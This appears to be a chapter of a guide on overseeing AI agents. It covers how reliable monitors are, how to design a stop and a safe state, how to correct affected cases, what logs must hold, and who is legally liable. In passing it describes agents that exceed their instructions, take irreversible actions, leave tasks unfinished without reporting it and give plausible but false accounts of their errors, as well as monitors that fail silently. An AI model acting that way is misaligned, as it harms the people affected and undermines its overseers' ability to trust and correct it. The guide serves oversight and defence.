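share of alerts that are real = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. They set it so that 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alert. By their figures, a quarter of all alerts would identify real failures if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would if 1% of runs failed. These figures imply that the monitor detects about 63% of failures.

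If the benefits agency had a monitor this good and 1% of its 5,000 daily letters were wrong, the monitor would flag about 32 of the 50 wrong letters and miss the other 18. It would also flag 495 correct letters. Checking the alerts at six minutes each would take 53 hours of work a day. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs so that people review the most suspicious first, not to replace human review.

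Many deployers ask a language model whether the agent succeeded. In the same tests, this model called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence scores separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. The model read the conversation, but success depended on what the agent had changed in a database. A failed run could end as politely as a successful one. An ordinary program that compares the database with the customer's request might be a better monitor.

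These tests used small, older models, and buyers usually can't see the internal activity of commercial models. Anthropic's classifier did much better, blocking 89% of planted dangerous commands, probably because the danger was visible in the text of the command. AI monitors therefore seem better at spotting a forbidden action than a task that an agent has left unfinished without reporting it.

A monitor can also share the agent's blind spots, most obviously when an agent checks its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in someone else's. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5% across the models tested, which newer models have since replaced.

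Using a different model to check the agent helps, but its errors may not be independent of the agent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at checking one another.

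Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written this material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than 40%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer.

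Monitors can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 automatic checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The problem was discovered when someone deliberately introduced a fault and a check didn't react. Deployers should regularly introduce faults to test their monitors. They should also keep a permanent record of every alert, as Naagarajan and Streif advise, because otherwise someone could use a monitor to find failures and quietly discard them.

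### Choosing a safe state

The safe state is the condition a system falls back to when stopped, chosen so that stopping does the least harm. Switching everything off may not be safe. For example, an insulin pump needs to keep delivering a background dose when its automation stops.

| System | What continues after a simple shutdown | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | Open positions gain or lose value | Cancel open orders, block new purchases and let a named person reduce the positions |
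| Prescription renewals | Patients run out of tablets | Send requests to a clinic, starting with patients who have the fewest tablets left |
| Court documents | Filing deadlines keep running | Give a solicitor the drafts and a list of deadlines |
| Payment demands | Letters already sent lead to deductions from wages | Stop sending letters, and suspend deductions and deadlines |

Suppose a trading agent buys $50,000 of shares and is about to make a second trade to protect against a fall in the market. If someone stops it between the two trades and the shares fall 4%, the owner loses $2,000 that the second trade might have recovered. Selling all the shares automatically could be worse, because someone may have stopped the agent over a false price.

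A deployer can also let staff stop one kind of action at a time. The benefits agency could block payment demands while still sending appointment reminders. Staff will probably stop an agent sooner if doing so doesn't shut down the whole office.

### Designing the stop

The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without a manager's permission, and shouldn't be penalised for a false alarm. Reed and colleagues argue that overseers of autonomous AI need access to its logs while it is running, clear routes for escalation and possibly the authority to suspend it. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it may pose a risk.

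Breaking a hard limit should stop the relevant action automatically. For less certain alarms, the deployer can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of stopping. It makes sense to stop first and investigate afterwards if:

chance the alarm is real × loss per hour × hours to investigate > cost of stopping for that time

Suppose a real fault would cost £10,000 an hour, an investigation takes two hours and stopping the agent for that long costs £1,000. If one alarm in four is real, leaving the agent running during the investigation costs an average of £5,000. Even if only 6% are real, it costs £1,200, so the agent should stop. But a deployer who stops a system for so many false alarms needs a safe state that is acceptable to the people it affects.

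The delay between the alarm and the stop matters as much as the delay before the alarm. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop its training run after the alert on 20 September. If the benefits agency sends its 5,000 letters over an eight-hour day, about 1,560 more letters would go out during the same delay. An automatic stop within a minute would limit that to about ten.

The stop must also work without relying on the agent to carry it out. EU trading firms must have a kill function, but most other deployers will have to build their own. The surest method is to cancel the agent's access at the payment system or the print room. The stop should also cover scheduled tasks, letters waiting to go out and any other agents it has started.

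Alarms shouldn't depend on the system they monitor. In one of Wu's cases, the assistant's message gateway was down for nine hours because three safeguards failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the alerts, another program recorded a warning without notifying anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Staff also need an instruction to stop the system before they repair it. Knight Capital's engineers increased the firm's losses by changing software that was still trading.

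When the agent is stopped, somebody has to do its work. Ten officers reviewing letters for seven hours a day, at six minutes a letter, can handle 700 of the usual 5,000. The agency should decide beforehand which letters go first. It should rehearse the handover every few months, and whenever the agent changes, by triggering an alarm without warning. In each rehearsal, it should measure how long the agent keeps acting after the alarm and check whether the officers can still do the work.

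### Finding and correcting every affected case

Suppose an agency discovers on 30 April that its agent has been using an income limit that went out of date on 1 April, and has sent 30,000 wrong letters. The agency has to do more than answer complaints. People could get their own debts cancelled on appeal under Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the scheme still ran from 2015 to 2019.

1. Save the logs, the instructions and the model version before anyone repairs the agent.
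2. Search for every letter that used the old limit, and recalculate the result. Then test the search on known complaints. If 40 people have complained about this error and the search finds only 36 of them, it is too narrow.
3. Suspend deductions and deadlines for everyone on the list at once, before checking each case. If a few people do owe the money, the agency can collect it later.
4. Withdraw the wrong demands, and send corrections to every organisation that received the false debts.
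5. Tell people what went wrong, what they no longer have to do and whom they can call. A person should approve this letter, and the faulty agent shouldn't send it.
6. Refund the money without making people apply, and compensate them for costs such as bank charges.

The deployer can usually restore the position after wrong trades by trading at the current price. If the agent has issued wrong prescriptions, the deployer should contact the patients in most danger first and arrange any tests they need.

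### What the log must hold

The search for affected letters works only if the log recorded which income limit the agent used. For each action, a log should hold:

- the case number, the time, the action, the amount and the recipient
- the data the agent read, as it stood at that moment, and the date of each item
- the versions of the model, instructions, rules and tools
- the mandate, and who gave it
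- each step the agent took, and the response it received
- the result of every check, and who approved or overrode anything
- confirmation from the outside system, such as the broker's record of the trade or proof of delivery
- every organisation that received the result
- every later alert, complaint, stop and correction

Gong lists several of these for agents that make payments, including who authorised the action, under what mandate, and whether the other party delivered the service. A link to the current file is not enough, because someone may have corrected it since the agent read it. The log must also distinguish a blank field from one the agent couldn't open. During the 60-day failure in Wu's system, diagnostic tools that had been refused access returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

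The agent shouldn't be able to change or delete the log. Rao and colleagues note that records are often scattered across several systems, so each case needs the same number in all of them. The log will contain private information, so the deployer should limit who can read it and keep it only for as long as someone might need it to correct a decision. A simple way to test the log is to ask someone outside the team to reconstruct ten old decisions.

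### Finding the cause and deciding whether to restart

Wu looks for what triggered, amplified and concealed each failure. In the agency's case, the new income limit triggered the failure. Reliance on one outdated number amplified it across thousands of letters, and it stayed concealed because nobody compared that number with the published limit. Correcting the number would repair this fault, but the agency could make the same mistake the following April. When Wu's team fixed a programming error in one place, the same error appeared in eight other places two days later.

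A language-model agent's explanation of its mistake is weak evidence, because it may be plausible but false, as Reed and colleagues warn. A better method is to rerun the case several times, changing one input or instruction at a time. Even this may not trace the failure to one step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks, they could confirm for only 11% that a particular step had made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had given up. Reed and colleagues consider methods of correcting autonomous AI to be still a research topic.

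How much review the agent needs when it restarts depends on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | Restart |
|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong data, and the agent handles the affected cases correctly once someone corrects it | Review every action afterwards, while errors can still be reversed |
| A fault in the model, instructions or tools | Review every action beforehand, and start a new count of clean cases |
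| No known cause | Keep the action blocked, or let the agent only prepare drafts |

Someone who doesn't benefit from an early restart should decide when to restart the agent. They should first see the repaired agent correctly handle the affected cases and a sample of unaffected ones, since a repair can introduce new errors. In Wu's system, a fix for one silent failure caused 20 other programs to stop partway through.

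## Establishing who answers for a decision nobody reviewed

Repairing an AI agent doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed, and they will want to know who made the decision. Suppose an AI service renews a drug that a hospital had stopped, and the patient becomes seriously ill. Because no doctor signed the renewal, the patient doesn't know whom to ask, and the several companies and people involved can each blame somebody else.

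| Who | What they can say in defence | What others can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It made a general-purpose model and didn't choose to prescribe with it | It knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it |
| Maker of the renewal service | It couldn't inspect the model, and it warned clinics about missing hospital records | A safe product would refuse to renew without those records |
| Clinic that deployed the service | It bought a tested product and followed the instructions | It chose to let the service act without review |
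| Supervising doctor | Nobody showed them this renewal | They accepted the role and could have stopped the service |
| Patient, as the user | They answered every question honestly | They agreed to give complete information and left out the hospital stay |

All of them may be telling the truth. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, and that users often don't know the weaknesses. Some faults appear only when several companies' products work together, so nobody knows about them beforehand. Artzt and deVadoss would assign responsibility first to whoever gave the agent its authority, which in this example would be the clinic, and would attach legal duties to the choice to let it act without review.

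### Whose act is it?

In US contract law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) proposed rules for software that acts "without review or action by an individual". The official comments treat such software as a tool, so the software's acts count as those of the person using it. If a company's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the company has placed the order. Massachusetts adopted one of the rules as the General Court's *Section 14*, under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what either was doing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted UETA.

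The rule works for language-model agents because it doesn't depend on how the software reached its decision. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition. A vague instruction is a harder case. The law firm Goodwin's *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to replace an old coffee maker and gets a $1,200 espresso machine. Goodwin thinks the buyer would generally have to honour the purchase, but warns that UETA's drafters had much simpler systems in mind.

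UETA lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's automated website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the right also covers purchases made by agents that don't ask for confirmation. The official comments offer little support for this reading, because they limit the right to a person's own mistake in dealing with somebody else's system. An agent's mistake falls under ordinary contract law, so the coffee drinker may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

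UETA also leaves most securities matters to other law, so responsibility for a share trade depends mainly on the customer's agreement with the broker. And because UETA determines who is bound by a contract, it doesn't help a patient or someone who receives a false demand.

### Two programs and an absurd price

It is harder to accept that software can bind its owner when the price is obviously wrong. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on the exchange, so the exchange ran short of orders. Its software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

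The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether so its software would always have a price to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on its contract claim, with one of the five judges dissenting. A court can set a contract aside if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but no person at either firm knew about these trades as they happened. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit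 that. The court found that he was mainly protecting B2C2 against unexpected events.

This test relies on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so the programmer's intentions explain what it does. Suppose a customer tells a language-model agent to look for bargains, and overnight it buys a share at a hundredth of the usual price. The developer has never heard of the share and the customer is asleep. Under the majority's test, perhaps nobody had the relevant knowledge, and the customer could keep a windfall that any human trader would have recognised as an error. The agent might even have logged that the seller had probably mistyped the price. A court would then have to decide whether something recorded by software counts as its owner's knowledge.

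Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test suits language-model agents better because nobody has to trace an intention through the software. The drawback is that a firm couldn't be sure a completed trade would stand. Reed and colleagues describe a similar rule in a United Nations model law, which makes the user responsible unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

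### A chatbot's wrong answer

Companies have had little success blaming their software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him he couldn't. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

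Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision fits a chatbot better than an agent that takes actions, because Moffatt had relied on a statement, whereas someone whose shares an agent sells by mistake may not have relied on one. The claim also required a lack of reasonable care, so a firm that had tested its software thoroughly might have won.

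Legal scholars disagree about whether a firm can be careless if nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Reed and colleagues cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply in effect that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so a deployer ought to expect this. Their argument is convincing when an agent buys the wrong share or emails a customer's file to a stranger, but Selbst's is stronger when the harm is of a new kind.

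Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, expects courts to hold deployers to something close to strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it was careful. The pending cases are still about fault, however. In one, families claim that the insurer UnitedHealth wrongly denied care to elderly patients by using a model it knew was unreliable. The court has ordered the company to disclose information about the algorithm that the families could hardly have obtained otherwise. Developers may also have to defend themselves. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

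### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate the decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

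A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody else make the final decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and wouldn't tell her how it had weighed the information about her. It also said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing her case thought this argument would leave a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

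In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects. If a deployer keeps a reviewer only to satisfy Article 22, and that reviewer accepts nearly every output, a court may find that the software made the decision.

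The UK has replaced Article 22 with looser rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. Firms can generally let software make significant decisions alone if they inform the person affected, allow that person to respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated unless a human was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone doesn't exempt it. But the right to human intervention usually helps only after the decision, and only if the person affected knows about it.

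Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of systems the act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Most of these systems need human supervision, but not human approval of each decision. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a system like Robodebt could fall outside Article 14, as might the control formulas in many insulin pumps.

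| Rule | Trades | Doses and prescriptions | Legal and official notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Rarely, because a trade the customer asked for is seldom a decision about the customer | Probably, with stricter conditions for health data | Yes for a decision that someone owes a debt, probably not for a reminder |
| UK replacement | Rarely, for the same reason | Probably, with tighter limits for health data | The same notices, with human intervention on request |
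| AI Act Article 14 | No | Yes, for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Public benefit decisions, but not private debt letters |

None of these rules protects Robinhood's customers in the US or patients in Utah's prescription pilot, for which the state waived some of its licensing rules.

### Liability for a defective product

Someone injured by a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. As Blycha and colleagues note, a court also considers whether the product can keep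 learning after it is sold. The maker remains responsible for updates it controls and can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a faulty dose could claim under it, but an investor whose agent bought the wrong shares could not, and someone who paid a false demand could claim only if the experience made them ill. Products sold before the deadline stay under the old rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims over careless use still depend mainly on national law.

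In Britain, a Law Commission discussion paper from July 2025 considered whether harmed people might have nobody to sue. It raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that a claimant could sue the agent itself, but didn't recommend it. An agent has no money unless the law makes somebody provide it, so legal personality could protect the deployer instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also argues that the UK needs updated legal frameworks for AI agents.

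Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, while giving developers and other suppliers a share of responsibility that reflects what they knew and could have prevented. This is fair between the companies, but a patient can't know how to divide the blame. Joint liability, which Better Markets describes as the usual approach when several firms contribute to a harm, would solve this problem. The patient could recover the full amount from one company, which could then recover part of it from the others.

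Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to a legal person and having software check its legal authority as it acts. With a register, the patient could find out whom to sue, but not whether the renewal was wrong. Blycha and colleagues consider strict liability an open question and warn that it could discourage firms from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk. Their scheme still needs to be tested in practice.

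### Terms that move the risk to the user

Deployers often try to settle these questions in their terms of use, but those terms may bind the deployer too. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible, so customers bore the cost of a bad trade. When Quoine later wanted to cancel trades itself, B2C2 cited this term against it. Quoine pointed to a separate risk statement on its website, which reserved a right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal found that nothing in Quoine's contract with B2C2 gave it that right.

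In prescribing, a patient's recorded choice could work much like a contract term. Under the state's recommendation, Doctronic would record why a patient declined a health-record check or video appointment. If the AI then renewed a drug that a hospital had stopped, the company could argue that the patient had accepted the risk. But the patient may have declined because they didn't know the record contained anything important. US courts have also often refused to enforce waivers of liability for careless medical care, notably in a 1963 California case.

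Terms that put all responsibility on users may be too unfair for a court to enforce, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. They also bind only people who have agreed to them. Someone who receives a false demand from a landlord's agent never accepted the software company's terms.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

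This can happen even when the person really was at fault. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver failed to do her job, but it required her to stay alert for hours while rarely having to intervene, which few people can do reliably.

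Naming no one as responsible is also a poor solution. Reed and colleagues quote a British regulatory review's concern that the regulator may be unable to identify anyone responsible for the result when firms delegate work to AI. UK financial rules already address this for firms in general by making named senior managers answerable for parts of the business.

Whether naming a responsible person helps depends on what that person controls. Suppose a service renews 5,000 prescriptions a day and makes one doctor responsible for them all. In a seven-hour day, the doctor could spend about five seconds on each. Blaming the doctor for a wrong renewal would be unfair, and the threat of blame wouldn't make the other renewals safer. It would make more sense to hold the doctor responsible for decisions they can make, such as which drugs the service can renew, how many renewals it handles and when to stop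 it. For that, they would need the power to refuse a release and the money to hire reviewers.

The same job can also become a moral crumple zone as the system grows. One solicitor may be able to answer for all of Garfield's present claims, but if the firm handled 100 times as many without more staff, having that solicitor answer for them would protect clients and debtors much less.

The deployer can apply Artzt and deVadoss' conditions for meaningful oversight by taking a past failure and asking whether the named person would have seen it, been allowed to stop the agent and had time to do so. If not, the deployer should change the person's role before releasing the agent, or give the responsibility to the manager who designed the role.

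### What to settle in writing before release

1. Which organisation answers to a harmed person, with one address for claims. The companies can divide the cost among themselves later.
2. What the agent may do, who gave it that authority and who can change it.
3. What suppliers must disclose, including known weaknesses, planned updates and failures at other customers.
4. Who keeps the logs, and who must hand them over if someone makes a claim. They should last at least as long as people have to sue.
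5. Who pays for each kind of error, and up to what amount. If a supplier limits its liability to a year's fees of £24,000, it would cover little more than a quarter of the £90,000 of harm in the earlier example of wrong letters.
6. Which errors the deployer will put right whatever its terms of use allow, such as a trade in a company the customer never named.
7. How an affected person can reach someone with the power to change the decision, and how soon that person must reply.
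8. Who is responsible for the system, what they can stop and what resources they have. The deployer should also agree not to blame them for decisions they had no realistic chance to see.
9. What the insurance covers, including wrong actions by software when nobody was negligent.

An existing insurance policy may not cover an AI agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Specialist cover exists, and press reports at the launch of Utah's pilot described a malpractice policy that covers Doctronic's AI.

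The deployer should also check whether the policy treats claims caused by the same error as one claim or many. Suppose 1,500 people each claim £200 because of letters based on the same outdated income limit, and the deployer has to pay the first £1,000 of any claim. The insurer pays nothing if each letter counts as a separate claim, but £299,000 if they all count as one, unless the policy has a lower maximum per claim.
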